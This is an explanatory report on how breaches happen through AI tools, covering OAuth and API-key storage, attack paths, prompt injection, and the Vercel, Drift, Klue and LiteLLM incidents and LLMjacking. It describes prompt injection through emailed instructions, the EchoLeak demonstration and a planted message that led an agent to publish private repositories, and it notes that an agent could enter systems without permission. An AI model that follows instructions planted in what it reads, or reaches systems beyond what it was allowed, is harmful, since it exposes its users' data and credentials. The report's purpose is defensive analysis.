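# How Security Breaches Happen Through AI Tools and Agent-Connected Platforms

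## AI tools, the access they hold, and what counts as a breach

An AI tool is a product built on an AI model that a person or company connects to its own data or accounts. Some AI tools only search and summarise what they can read. Others work as agents that carry out a task in several steps by using other software, such as a mail system, a code host or a cloud account. These agent-connected platforms require proof that a request is authorised, so the agent uses its own credentials or its user's. Six cyber security agencies from five countries warned in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations share them between agents, protect them badly or never change them. An attacker who steals credentials, or tricks the agent into using them, gains the permissions of a trusted user.

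### One task and its credentials

Suppose a developer at a small software company asks an agent to read the bug reports that customers have emailed, fix one of the bugs and propose the change to the company's code. The job might take a few minutes, and it depends on four credentials, each in a different place.

An outside application usually gets access to a mailbox through OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another without the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords instead. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and could reach far more of the account than it needed. A break-in at any one application exposed the password and all the data it protected. Under OAuth, the developer signs in with the mail provider and approves the request on a consent screen. The provider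 then issues the application an OAuth access token, a string of characters that represents a list of permitted actions, called its scope, and a limited lifetime. The provider may also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire, so access can continue long after the developer approved it.

Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes a Gmail connection that lets Claude search, read, send, reply to and forward mail. By default, Claude asks the user to approve each message before sending it, though owners of business accounts can let members turn this off. Google's consent screen, however, covers sending from the start. Because the approval step is part of Anthropic's product and not the access token, a thief who copied the token into other software could send mail without the user's approval.

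Anthropic keeps the tokens for remote connections encrypted in a vault on its own systems, while extensions that run on the user's computer store theirs on that computer. Someone who breaks into either the AI company or the user's computer could therefore misuse the tokens kept there. How much access the intruder gets depends on the token's scope, which is often wider than the job requires. Anthropic acknowledges that if a connected service does not list the permissions it needs, Claude falls back on a published list that may be broader. Users can also grant more access than necessary. Context.ai, an AI company quoted in The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026), said that at least one employee of the hosting company Vercel had granted its product "Allow All" permissions.

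An attacker doesn't need the token to reach the agent. Anyone can send the company an email, and the agent will pass its text to the model. If the email contains instructions written for the model, and the model follows them, the prompt injection has succeeded. The developer doesn't have to be at the keyboard. According to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, a user can set up a task that starts when a new Gmail message arrives, with conditions on the sender or subject.

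To interpret the bug report, the agent's software has to call an AI model, which often runs on another company's servers. If the developer's company pays for the model directly, the software sends an API key, a secret string that the model's provider uses to identify the program and bill the company. The key may be stored in a settings file. A company that uses many models may instead run an AI gateway, software that routes requests to all of them and stores the keys in one place. Developers then don't need to keep their own keys, but an attacker who breaks into the gateway can get all the keys. Anyone who copies a key can run models at the owner's expense, which security people call LLMjacking.

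Next the agent needs the code, which the company keeps on a host such as GitHub. It may reach the code through an MCP server, a program that gives agents tools or data using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes remote servers, which typically serve many users, and local servers, which run on the developer's own machine. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, local servers should take their credentials "from the environment", meaning from the settings of the machine or process they run in.

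*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the credentials that a coding agent on a developer's laptop typically inherits: a key for logging in to other machines, a GitHub token, a cloud account profile, and a token for publishing software packages. These are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds them, from any computer. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that MCP servers often run with all the privileges of the user who started them, so an agent under an attacker's control can reach any credential that user can. Malware on the same laptop can read the same credential files without using the agent.

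Many developers have not adopted safer ways to grant access, such as OAuth. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens (long-lived strings that stand in for a user's password), and only 8.5% used OAuth. These second-hand figures describe published code and do not show how many companies run the servers or what the keys give access to.

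How much a stolen token exposes depends a good deal on its type. A program that assigns work to GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can use a fine-grained personal access token. GitHub requires this token to have read and write permission for code, issues, proposed changes and automated actions, but its owner can limit it to a single repository, the store for one project's code. An older "classic" token with the "repo" scope can reach every repository its owner can. A developer who chooses the classic token for convenience therefore gives the program access to all of those projects, even if it only needs to fix a bug in one. The theft may also be hard to notice, because requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the service that receives them. This is one reason Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends tokens that expire quickly.

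Finally, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed code change that other developers can inspect. If they accept it, an automated release pipeline builds the software and publishes it to users. The pipeline needs its own credentials, including one for publishing under the company's name. Someone who can alter what the pipeline runs may be able to copy those credentials or ship altered software to every customer. Shipping altered software this way would be a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through a supplier they trust.

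GitHub restricts this last step in several ways. Copilot's cloud agent can push changes to only one branch, a separate line of work within the repository. It cannot approve or merge its own proposal, and by default the automated workflows start only after a person with write access has reviewed the code and approved the run, though administrators can let them start automatically. GitHub also withholds comments by people without write access from the agent and removes some hidden text, which would stop some attempts at prompt injection. GitHub still warns that the agent could leak code or other sensitive information, by accident or because of malicious input.

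### From first access to loss

An attack path is the sequence of steps from an attacker's first access to the final loss, and it has up to four stages. First access is the attacker's initial contact with a system or with the material an agent reads. The attacker then gains authority by obtaining a credential or control over something that has one, and uses that authority to move to other systems. The last stage is the loss, which can be copied data, stolen money, a bill for someone else's computing, or altered software.

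The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an invented case that contains all four. An organisation adds another supplier's scheduling component to its customer support ticket agent without checking what the component may do. An attacker gains first access by compromising the component. The agent keeps relying on earlier permission checks, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a new check each time. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, and the organisation loses data and money.

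Real cases often have fewer stages. A thief who finds a working API key in a public file and runs up a bill goes almost directly from first access to loss. First access also doesn't require a break-in. In the bug-report example, it could be an email that the company welcomed, and the attacker gains authority only when the model follows its instructions. Separating the stages also helps in reading incident reports, because investigators may know exactly how an intruder got in but not what they took.

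### What the AI component does in an attack

The AI component can give an attacker a way into a company. If the company connects a small AI product to its mail or files, an attacker who breaks into the product's maker can use that connection to reach the company. The component can also be a store of credentials, like the vault, the gateway and the laptop above, in which case the attacker wants the credentials and not the model. Often the same product is both an entry point and a credential store.

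In prompt injection, the component instead carries an attacker's instructions. The attacker may not need to steal any credentials, because the agent uses its own valid token to do something its user never wanted. Security engineers call a trusted program manipulated in this way a confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that the resulting logs look legitimate, since a trusted identity did perform each action. Cancelling a stolen token shuts out the thief, but replacing the token doesn't stop prompt injection if the agent still reads the attacker's text.

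Sometimes attackers steal or abuse the AI component itself, as in LLMjacking, where they seek the victim's paid access to models. An agent can also be the intruder if, without direction from an outside attacker, it enters a system that its operators had no permission to enter.

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software risks, takes a different approach with its top ten list of things that go wrong with agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises the list, which includes redirected goals, misused tools, abused identities and compromised suppliers. The list is useful to someone building an agent, but less useful for working out what part the AI played in a particular breach, because one breach may involve several of these risks.

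None of these roles covers a criminal who merely uses AI as a tool, which is a separate subject. If someone writes a convincing fraudulent email with a chatbot and a clerk types a password into a fake website, the victim's AI tools weren't involved, and the victim may not have any. The distinction is not always clear. Ganesan describes malicious software packages from 2025 that used AI programs already installed on developers' machines to search for secrets. This counts as abuse of an AI component because the programs belonged to the victims and had whatever access the victims had given them.

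### Would ordinary software have made a difference?

A useful test for each case is to imagine ordinary software, such as a calendar application, with the same token in the same place, and retrace the attack path to see whether the breach would have happened the same way.

A plain theft of tokens usually works the same way whether or not the program holding them uses AI, because the thief needs only the token. Hardt was already concerned in 2012 about break-ins at outside applications, and his example of an application with access to someone's account was a photo-printing service. Similarly, the six agencies call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to protect them within their existing security frameworks.

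Prompt injection seems to be the clearest difference between AI agents and ordinary software. A calendar application may display a hostile email, but it will not follow instructions in the email to forward the company's files. But outsiders can misdirect ordinary programs too. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes a confused-deputy flaw in which attackers use stolen authorization codes to obtain access tokens through an MCP server without the user's consent. The attack does not depend on a model misreading anything. According to Ganesan, agents differ because any text they read while working is a potential command. They also start other programs that their own safeguards do not observe, and they act faster than a person can check. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher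 and colleagues (2026) still ask industry how AI agents differ from other software agents.

Many cases will fall somewhere in between. The calendar comparison seems unfair, because an agent is not much use without broad access, whereas nobody would give a calendar application access to all their mail, files and code. AI can therefore make a breach larger without changing how the breach works. The familiar remedies of narrower permissions and shorter-lived credentials still apply, and a company can adopt them without first solving prompt injection.

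### Demonstrations, exploited vulnerabilities and confirmed breaches

Writing on AI security tends to group very different events together. Ganesan's table of five "documented incidents" includes an attack in which a planted message led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories, and another in which malicious packages took credentials from 1,079 developer machines. The entry for the first attack doesn't show whether anyone outside a research team lost anything. To learn how often AI tools lead to breaches, a reader needs to separate such events, and three labels are enough for most cases.

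A demonstration is an attack that researchers carry out under their own control, with no known victim. In 2025, for example, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data, an attack called EchoLeak. A demonstration can prove that an attack works, but not that criminals have used it.

An exploited vulnerability is a flaw that attackers are known to have used, even if nobody has named a victim. The term includes such flaws in gateways and other AI servers open to the internet. In May 2025, for example, the US cyber agency CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a program for building agents, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

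A breach counts as confirmed when the affected organisation has acknowledged unauthorised access, or when an investigation or court has established it. Vercel (2026), for example, acknowledged that an intruder reached its internal systems after a compromise of Context.ai. "Confirmed" applies only to the access, and the evidence for the intruder's identity and the amount of data taken may be much weaker.

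## Stolen access tokens held by AI services

The breach at Vercel, a hosting company, began when an employee signed up for an AI product made by Context.ai and approved its request for access to a work Google account. That approval created a credential outside Vercel's control, and an intruder who broke into Context.ai's systems later used it. In two other confirmed breaches, at Salesloft Drift in 2025 and Klue in 2026, intruders stole the same kind of credential from the supplier and used it against many of the supplier's customers at once.

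### Why a stolen token keeps working

Once a user approves an application, Google issues it an access token and a refresh token. Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* that Google ties both tokens to that one application, which stores them on its own servers so it can call Google's services later.

AI services store refresh tokens so that their agents can keep working while the user is away. An agent that sorts mail overnight may still be running when its access token expires, and the refresh token lets the service get a new one without further approval from the user. Google's access tokens usually last about an hour. *Access Token Lifetime*, part of an online guide to OAuth, gives a typical range of several hours to a couple of weeks for services that issue both access and refresh tokens.

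A refresh token is therefore usually more valuable to a thief than an access token. According to *Refresh Tokens*, from the same guide, the service never gives the application an expiry date for a refresh token. Nango, which sells integration software, lists several events that end a Google refresh token, such as the user removing the application or six months passing without anyone using the token. Regular use therefore keeps it from expiring through inactivity. The OAuth standard makes theft less useful by requiring an application that has its own secret to present it when refreshing a token, but an intruder on the application's servers may find both the secret and the token there.

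Whether a stolen Google token survives a password change depends partly on what it can access. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password cancels the access and refresh tokens of applications that can reach the user's mail, with some exceptions, including applications built with Google's scripting tool, Apps Script. A stolen token that covers only files or a calendar may well survive. Security writers often warn more broadly that stolen tokens survive a password change, and Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists this as a general property of OAuth applications. Even when a new password would cancel the token, the victim may see no reason to change it, because the password itself was not stolen.

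Login checks don't stop a thief with a stolen token because they happen at sign-in. The user already provided a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone, before approving the application. The service then accepts the token as evidence of that approval, whoever presents it. Microsoft (2026) described thieves who copied customer records in bulk from companies' Salesforce accounts without setting off the usual alarms for suspicious sign-ins.

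Such a theft can still leave traces. On its *Trust Center*, where it posted notices about the Drift breach, Salesloft told partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published set of network addresses, so a valid Drift token used from any other address was suspect. A company could have caught this by comparing addresses, but not by watching only for odd logins.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

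Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025 for individuals who wanted agents to help build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in a user's other applications through another company's service, which Context.ai has not named. Vercel never bought the product, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted the "Allow All" permissions.

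In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud platform where it ran the product. According to its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the company stopped the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer it had identified as affected, and closed both the AWS environment and the consumer product. It concluded only on April 19, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had also "likely" taken OAuth tokens belonging to some consumer users. The statement says the intruder appears to have used one of those tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, which contains Vercel's Google mail, files and other work applications.

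Vercel reported in its bulletin that the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into a Vercel environment. The attacker then listed and decrypted environment variables, the settings that customers store with Vercel for their programs to read, which often include database passwords and API keys. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value afterwards. The attacker got variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

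That marking was off by default at the time, according to Trend Micro, which estimates that a project commonly contains 10 to 30 variables. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypts all stored customer data, The Stack reported. The encryption did little to protect unmarked variables, because the attacker had reached Vercel's own systems, which could decrypt them.

The two accounts fit together, but they leave large gaps:

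- Context.ai has not explained how the intruder entered its AWS environment. A security firm traced the intrusion to malware on an employee's computer, a theory that Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls unconfirmed.
- Neither company has published the list of permissions behind "Allow All".
- A token lets its holder use an account's data within its scope, which is less than control of the whole account. Neither company has explained how the attacker got from one to the other.
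- Nor has Vercel disclosed how the attacker passed from the Workspace account to the employee's Vercel account. Trend Micro suggested three possibilities in April: a shared sign-in system, credentials found in mail or files, or another connected tool.
- Vercel gives no date for the attacker's first entry and no number of affected customers.

Vercel declared the incident closed on October 16, 2026. It had first identified "a limited subset" of customers as victims, then found a small number of additional compromised accounts in a wider search of its logs. The same search found a few customer accounts with signs of an unrelated compromise, which Vercel believes did not start on its systems. Working with GitHub, Microsoft, the package registry npm and the security company Socket, Vercel also confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes. Many developers build websites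 with those packages, so an altered one could have affected far more people than the stolen variables did.

The affected Vercel customers had not dealt with Context.ai and probably didn't know that a Vercel employee had. Vercel warned that deleting a project or an account was not enough, because a copied password or key still works wherever the customer uses it. Customers had to replace each password and key before deleting anything.

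### Drift and Klue

Access granted by one employee exposed Vercel. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, owns Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Customers had deliberately given Drift tokens so that it could work with their other systems. Many had connected it to Salesforce, the service where they keep records of sales, contacts and support requests.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. Mandiant found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. When Salesloft published these findings in September, CyberScoop pointed out that the company had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.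 According to Mandiant's final summary, the intruder used Salesloft's personal access tokens to search for secrets, and copied code and secrets stored in environment variables. Salesloft still hasn't published how the intruder obtained those tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from August 8 to at least August 18, the thief exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Google's investigators judged that credentials were the main target. Support records can contain credentials because people sometimes paste a key into a message when they ask for help. A theft of sales data could therefore lead to further break-ins at companies that had never used Drift.

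The incident also affected customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce, although Salesloft at first said it hadn't. On August 28 Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on August 9 to access mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

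Google's threat intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, which is the figure people usually quote for this breach. In September The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The true number could be much higher, because many victims may have chosen not to publish anything, but the figure of 700 counts possible victims rather than established thefts.

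The supplier in the third case is Klue, which Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, describes as an AI platform for competitive intelligence. Klue produces "battlecards", short reference documents for salespeople, and connects to Salesforce to make them easier to use. CrowdStrike finished investigating the breach on June 30, 2026. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that on June 11 an intruder used a previously stolen GitHub personal access token to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' other systems. The code collected customers' credentials, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

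The Drift intruder took tokens from a cloud environment, while the Klue intruder changed the software that used the tokens. Encrypting stored tokens is a sensible precaution, but it probably would not have stopped the Klue intruder, because a service has to decrypt a token to use it.

Klue's description of the stolen credential changed over time. In its first statement, Klue called it a "compromised legacy credential" (Poireault, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, 2026). Huntress, a security company among the victims, described it more specifically as a long-dormant API credential made for a prototype that Klue had abandoned (Help Net Security, *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*, 2026). BetaKit reported that it dated from a limited pilot in 2022. Klue's later summary of CrowdStrike's work refers only to the GitHub token. These may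 all be the same credential, but the summary doesn't connect them, and CrowdStrike could not establish how the intruder first got the token.

The Klue attack was over quickly. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the earliest activity Datadog saw to the early afternoon of June 11 (UTC). Salesforce warned Klue the next day, and Klue says it disabled the stolen GitHub access and replaced its OAuth credentials that morning. Datadog says Klue revoked the credentials for all customers on June 13. Extortion emails began arriving three days later.

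The thief did a lot of damage in about a day. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, which the US brokerage regulator sent to its member firms, reported that more than a dozen organisations had confirmed they were affected. Several were security companies. LastPass, a password manager, lost customers' names, phone numbers, email and physical addresses, and the contents of support requests, according to The Next Web's *LastPass says hackers stole customer data through a supply chain breach at Klue*. The thief did not get into LastPass's own infrastructure or its customers' encrypted password vaults.

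### Would a calendar application have failed the same way?

Most of these breaches could have happened through software without AI. If Context.ai had made a calendar application with the same permissions, the thief could have used its tokens in the same way. Drift could have been a program that copied website enquiries into Salesforce, and Klue a plain document library, with the same result. None of the published accounts describes anyone tricking a model, or a model taking a harmful action on its own.

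Arcade blames the Vercel breach on a "decades-old pattern" in which an outside application stores many users' long-lived, broad tokens on its servers and becomes an attractive target. The two companies' statements support this diagnosis, though Arcade sells security products for agents and so has an interest in how people diagnose the problem. Wiz compares the breach to Midnight Blizzard's campaign against Microsoft, which did not depend on an AI product. Midnight Blizzard, a state-aligned hacking group, abused OAuth applications to keep its access.

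The "AI" label in headlines about Drift is especially loose because it describes what the product was for and explains very little about how the theft happened. In *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler introduced Drift as part of a platform with dozens of AI agents that research accounts and identify buyers. Salesloft told customers that the incident had not affected its AI agents, which kept working on data they already had.

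Context.ai is a harder case, because its agents needed broad access to be useful and the request may have seemed reasonable to someone signing up. The product was also new, and anyone could sign up without going through a purchasing process. Context.ai later called the feature that connected agents to other applications "experimental". If employees are more willing to give untested AI products wide access to their work accounts, companies will see more breaches of this kind, even though the thefts are old-fashioned. The three cases can't show whether employees are more willing.

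### Where each path could have been cut

#### Approval by an administrator

The earliest opportunity to stop the Vercel breach was at the consent screen. Google lets a company's administrators trust, limit or block individual applications and review those that employees have asked to use. Many companies may never have changed the default settings. Harshawat's *Restrict App Access in Google Workspace*, a software supplier's help page, says that by default users can give any outside application access to their Google data.

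Context.ai puts part of the responsibility on Vercel's internal settings, which it said "appear to have allowed" one employee's action to grant broad permissions in the company's Workspace. Vercel's bulletin begins with the compromise of "a small, third-party AI tool" and does not discuss the company's own approval settings. Both accounts can be true. *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, from the research firm Forrester, largely sides with Context.ai. It calls the incident predictable and blames a "definition gap" in Vercel's handling of third-party risk. A company that reviews only the suppliers it pays will overlook a product that an employee has simply signed up for.

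Requiring administrator approval would have been much less effective against the other two attacks. Salesloft asked Drift administrators to reconnect Salesforce after the breach, which suggests that the original connections were also official. LastPass's sales and marketing teams used Klue as a normal supplier. An administrator who reviewed either product before the breach would have had little reason to refuse it.

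#### Narrower scopes

Limiting what a token can reach helps even when the supplier's security fails completely. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which it says significantly reduced the risk to customer data. The Klue attack offers more direct evidence, because Datadog's researchers saw the thief's requests fail for several reasons, one of which was that the connected account lacked permission to read the requested table.

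Narrower permissions would probably have helped at Vercel as well, but nobody outside the investigation can tell which ones. Granting access only to files would have been safer if the attacker found a password in the employee's mail, but not if the password was in a document.

Vercel could also have limited the damage later in the attack. If it had treated every environment variable as sensitive by default, the attacker might have gained the same access but found far less to read. Vercel has since announced "stronger defaults" for managing variables.

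#### Deleting access that nobody uses

Sophos, which reported on Secureworks' use of Drift as well as its own, said Secureworks had stopped using the product and shut down all its connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts. This is the clearest example in the three cases of routine cleanup keeping a company from being exposed. If Huntress was right about the dormant credential, the same cleanup at Klue would have stopped the intruder at the first step. Klue has since blocked personal access tokens across its GitHub organisation and moved to credentials that expire automatically.

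Shutting down a product does not necessarily invalidate its access tokens. When Context.ai closed the AWS environment in March, it removed its own copies, but a stolen copy works until the token expires or someone revokes it. Users can revoke a token by removing the application from their accounts, but few think to do so for a product they have stopped using.

#### Revoking tokens after the first sign of trouble

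Context.ai knew in March that someone had broken into the environment behind a product that connected to its users' other applications. The weakest part of its account is that it describes a shutdown and a forensic investigation, but no revocation of users' tokens at that time. Cancelling every token as a precaution would have caused very little disruption, since the company was closing the product anyway.

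It is less certain that revocation would have protected Vercel. According to Trend Micro, the attacker entered the employee's Workspace account in March and moved into Vercel's systems in March or April. If the attacker had collected what was needed from the Workspace account before Context.ai noticed the intrusion, revocation would have come too late. Neither Vercel nor Context.ai has published dates precise enough to show whether this happened.

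Nobody at Salesloft appears to have recognised the first incident. The intruder was in the GitHub account for months. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on August 20, twelve days after the earliest known theft. OAuth made revocation easier because Salesloft could invalidate all the affected tokens centrally by replacing the keys that identified Drift to other services. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to cancel each key themselves.

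As the Klue attack showed, a supplier that cuts off access within about a day can still lose the data of many customers, because the thief's software queries their accounts automatically. Restricting where a token works would take effect sooner. Salesloft, which has since combined with the sales-software company Clari, now publishes the addresses that Clari's systems use so that customers can refuse connections from anywhere else. In both the Drift and Klue attacks, the thief connected from outside addresses that the suppliers later listed, so such a restriction could have blocked those requests. It would not stop an intruder who sent the requests from the supplier's own servers.

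The companies involved in the Drift and Klue breaches mostly placed the fault with someone else, or at least outside their main product. Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, SecurityWeek reported, and pointed to the compromise of its GitHub account. Google stressed that neither Workspace nor the core Salesforce platform was at fault. Salesforce (2026) said much the same about the Klue breach, locating the problem in Klue's connection rather than its own platform. Klue's chief executive, Jason Smith, called the breach "a deliberate criminal act". These statements may all be accurate, but they are of limited use to a customer whose records were in Salesforce and whose token was at Klue. By contrast, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had the text of its customers' support cases stolen through Drift, apologised and accepted responsibility for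 the tools it had chosen.

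## Keys stored in AI gateways and agent platforms

Drift and Klue held tokens that gave access to their customers' sales records. AI gateways and agent platforms hold API keys for AI models. In October 2026, intruders broke into a series of companies that store such keys. The breach at LiteLLM, which makes a widely used open-source gateway, is the best documented because the company published a detailed account two days after the attack became public.

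### Why the keys end up in one place

An AI gateway keeps a company's provider keys in one place, so the company can replace a key without finding every copy held by its programs and developers. The gateway adds the right provider's key to each request, passes the request on and records the cost. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, offers a similar hosted service called Console. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026), a team saves its own provider keys in Console, and its members can use the models without seeing the keys.

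Storing keys in a gateway improves on leaving them scattered across laptops and is probably the right choice for most companies. But the gateway, like Klue with its tokens, must hold every key in a usable form. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*, published by the security-testing firm NetSPI after an earlier attack on LiteLLM in March 2026, explains that one break-in therefore exposes a company's accounts with all of its AI providers.

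Agent platforms hold a wider range of credentials. An agent that reads support requests, edits code and updates a database needs access to all three systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agent systems combine users' prompts, company data and API keys, which makes them attractive targets. Hosting companies store many of the same secrets in their customers' environment variables.

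A gateway usually also has an administrator key. Its holder can manage the whole gateway, including the provider keys stored there, so stealing it can be as damaging as stealing all of them. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz checked 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that were open to the internet and found that 294 accepted an example administrator key, apparently because their owners had never replaced it. The key exposed the stored provider keys, and in tests it also led to permissions in the cloud accounts behind the gateways. This was a demonstration, and the figures don't show whether criminals had used the same access.

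### LiteLLM: from a published key to a malicious release

LiteLLM has confirmed that it was breached, and most public information about the breach comes from the company. Its account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), replaced its earlier status updates, some of which had turned out to be wrong.

On May 27, 2026, LiteLLM accidentally published a settings file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to its own installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running agents. The company soon noticed, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys it needed to revoke, but it never revoked the master key. Overwriting the file didn't remove copies that other people had already made, and the key kept working for four and a half months.

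On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the agent platform. The platform was an experiment in having agents propose code changes on GitHub. LiteLLM had given it a GitHub token from the account of the owner of the company's GitHub organisation, without narrowing the token's scope. The agents only needed to propose changes, but the token let them alter every repository the company had and the rules protecting those repositories. The damage could have stopped at the platform if LiteLLM had created a separate account for the agents and limited its permissions.

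GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before they make certain sensitive changes. According to Wang, that check does not apply to this type of token, because GitHub issues it after the user has already passed two-factor authentication.

The attacker took the owner's token and, at about 22:11 UTC the same day, began using it to collect more credentials. The attacker obtained those that LiteLLM had made available to the automated jobs that build and test its code, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. The attacker also got into several other internal systems and searched them for more keys, mainly AI model keys.

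The next step in the published timeline came eleven days later, when the attacker tried to get approval through the normal process for a change that would make LiteLLM's release pipeline take its code from a lookalike repository. This failed because LiteLLM tightly restricted approvals for that repository, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the restrictions off.

Publishing a release required one more approval. Normally, an authorised engineer starts the release and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish more often, so any two engineers could publish a release, with one starting it and the other approving it. The attacker had tokens from two engineers and used one for each step.

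The attack would probably have succeeded even if the rule had not been relaxed. LiteLLM acknowledges that anyone with the owner's token could have loosened or removed the rule. The company believes the attacker used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention in the logs. If so, the old rule would have made the attack easier to notice, but only a less powerful token on the agent platform would have made it much harder to carry out.

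The malicious release was available for a few hours on October 21. The times below (UTC) combine LiteLLM's account with the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026):

- **10:08 to 11:08:** The attacker overrides the protections and redirects the release pipeline.
- **11:39 to 11:40:** Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software.
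- **11:46:** The pipeline publishes container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software, on two other registries.
- **12:06:** Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack.
- **Shortly before 13:00:** LiteLLM becomes aware of the malicious release.
- **13:23:** PyPI quarantines the package.
- **14:20:** LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the container images, after waking the staff who had access to the registry.

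The package was therefore on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. It contained malware that stole credentials, and LiteLLM told anyone who had installed it on an internet-connected computer to assume their credentials had been stolen. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites a Microsoft finding that the malware was designed to run whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM.

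Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, which is not a count of victims. It also found that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon Web Services credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. This is good evidence that the malware worked on some users' machines, but by October 26 no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

In response, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account and began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers. It called the incident a "strong illustration" of the risk of not replacing a key that may have leaked.

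The attacker never had to trick a model. An ordinary program for filing code changes would have allowed the same attack if LiteLLM had given it the same token. AI matters more to the motive, since the attacker kept looking for access to models, first inside LiteLLM and then in its users' cloud accounts.

### Why AI keys are worth stealing

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking after cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency. Researchers published the first documented cases of LLMjacking in mid-2024. In both crimes the victim pays for the computing, but a stolen AI key can cost its owner far more in a short time.

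Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on several incidents that Mandiant handled in 2026 for victims in finance, retail, technology and transport. Attackers ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day at some organisations, and at some the total reached $1 million before the organisation cut them off, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). These cases were serious enough for companies to call in investigators, so the typical loss is probably much smaller.

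Thieves can sell stolen AI access instead of using it themselves. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, describes how one group breaks into companies and another pools the stolen access and sells subscriptions to it. One service charges about $60 a month for an unlimited plan, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google's researchers conclude that the service can only make a profit with stolen keys. The price gap supports this conclusion, but it would be weaker evidence if the service gave subscribers cheaper models than it advertises.

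One supplier that provides stolen keys to this service made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly a million dollars. The service has also told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

Stolen keys are also useful for distillation, which means training one model on large quantities of another model's output. A developer who needs that much output may also want to hide its identity. The Hacker News reported that in September 2026 Anthropic described labs that distilled models through fake accounts they had set up with stolen credit cards, login details and API keys.

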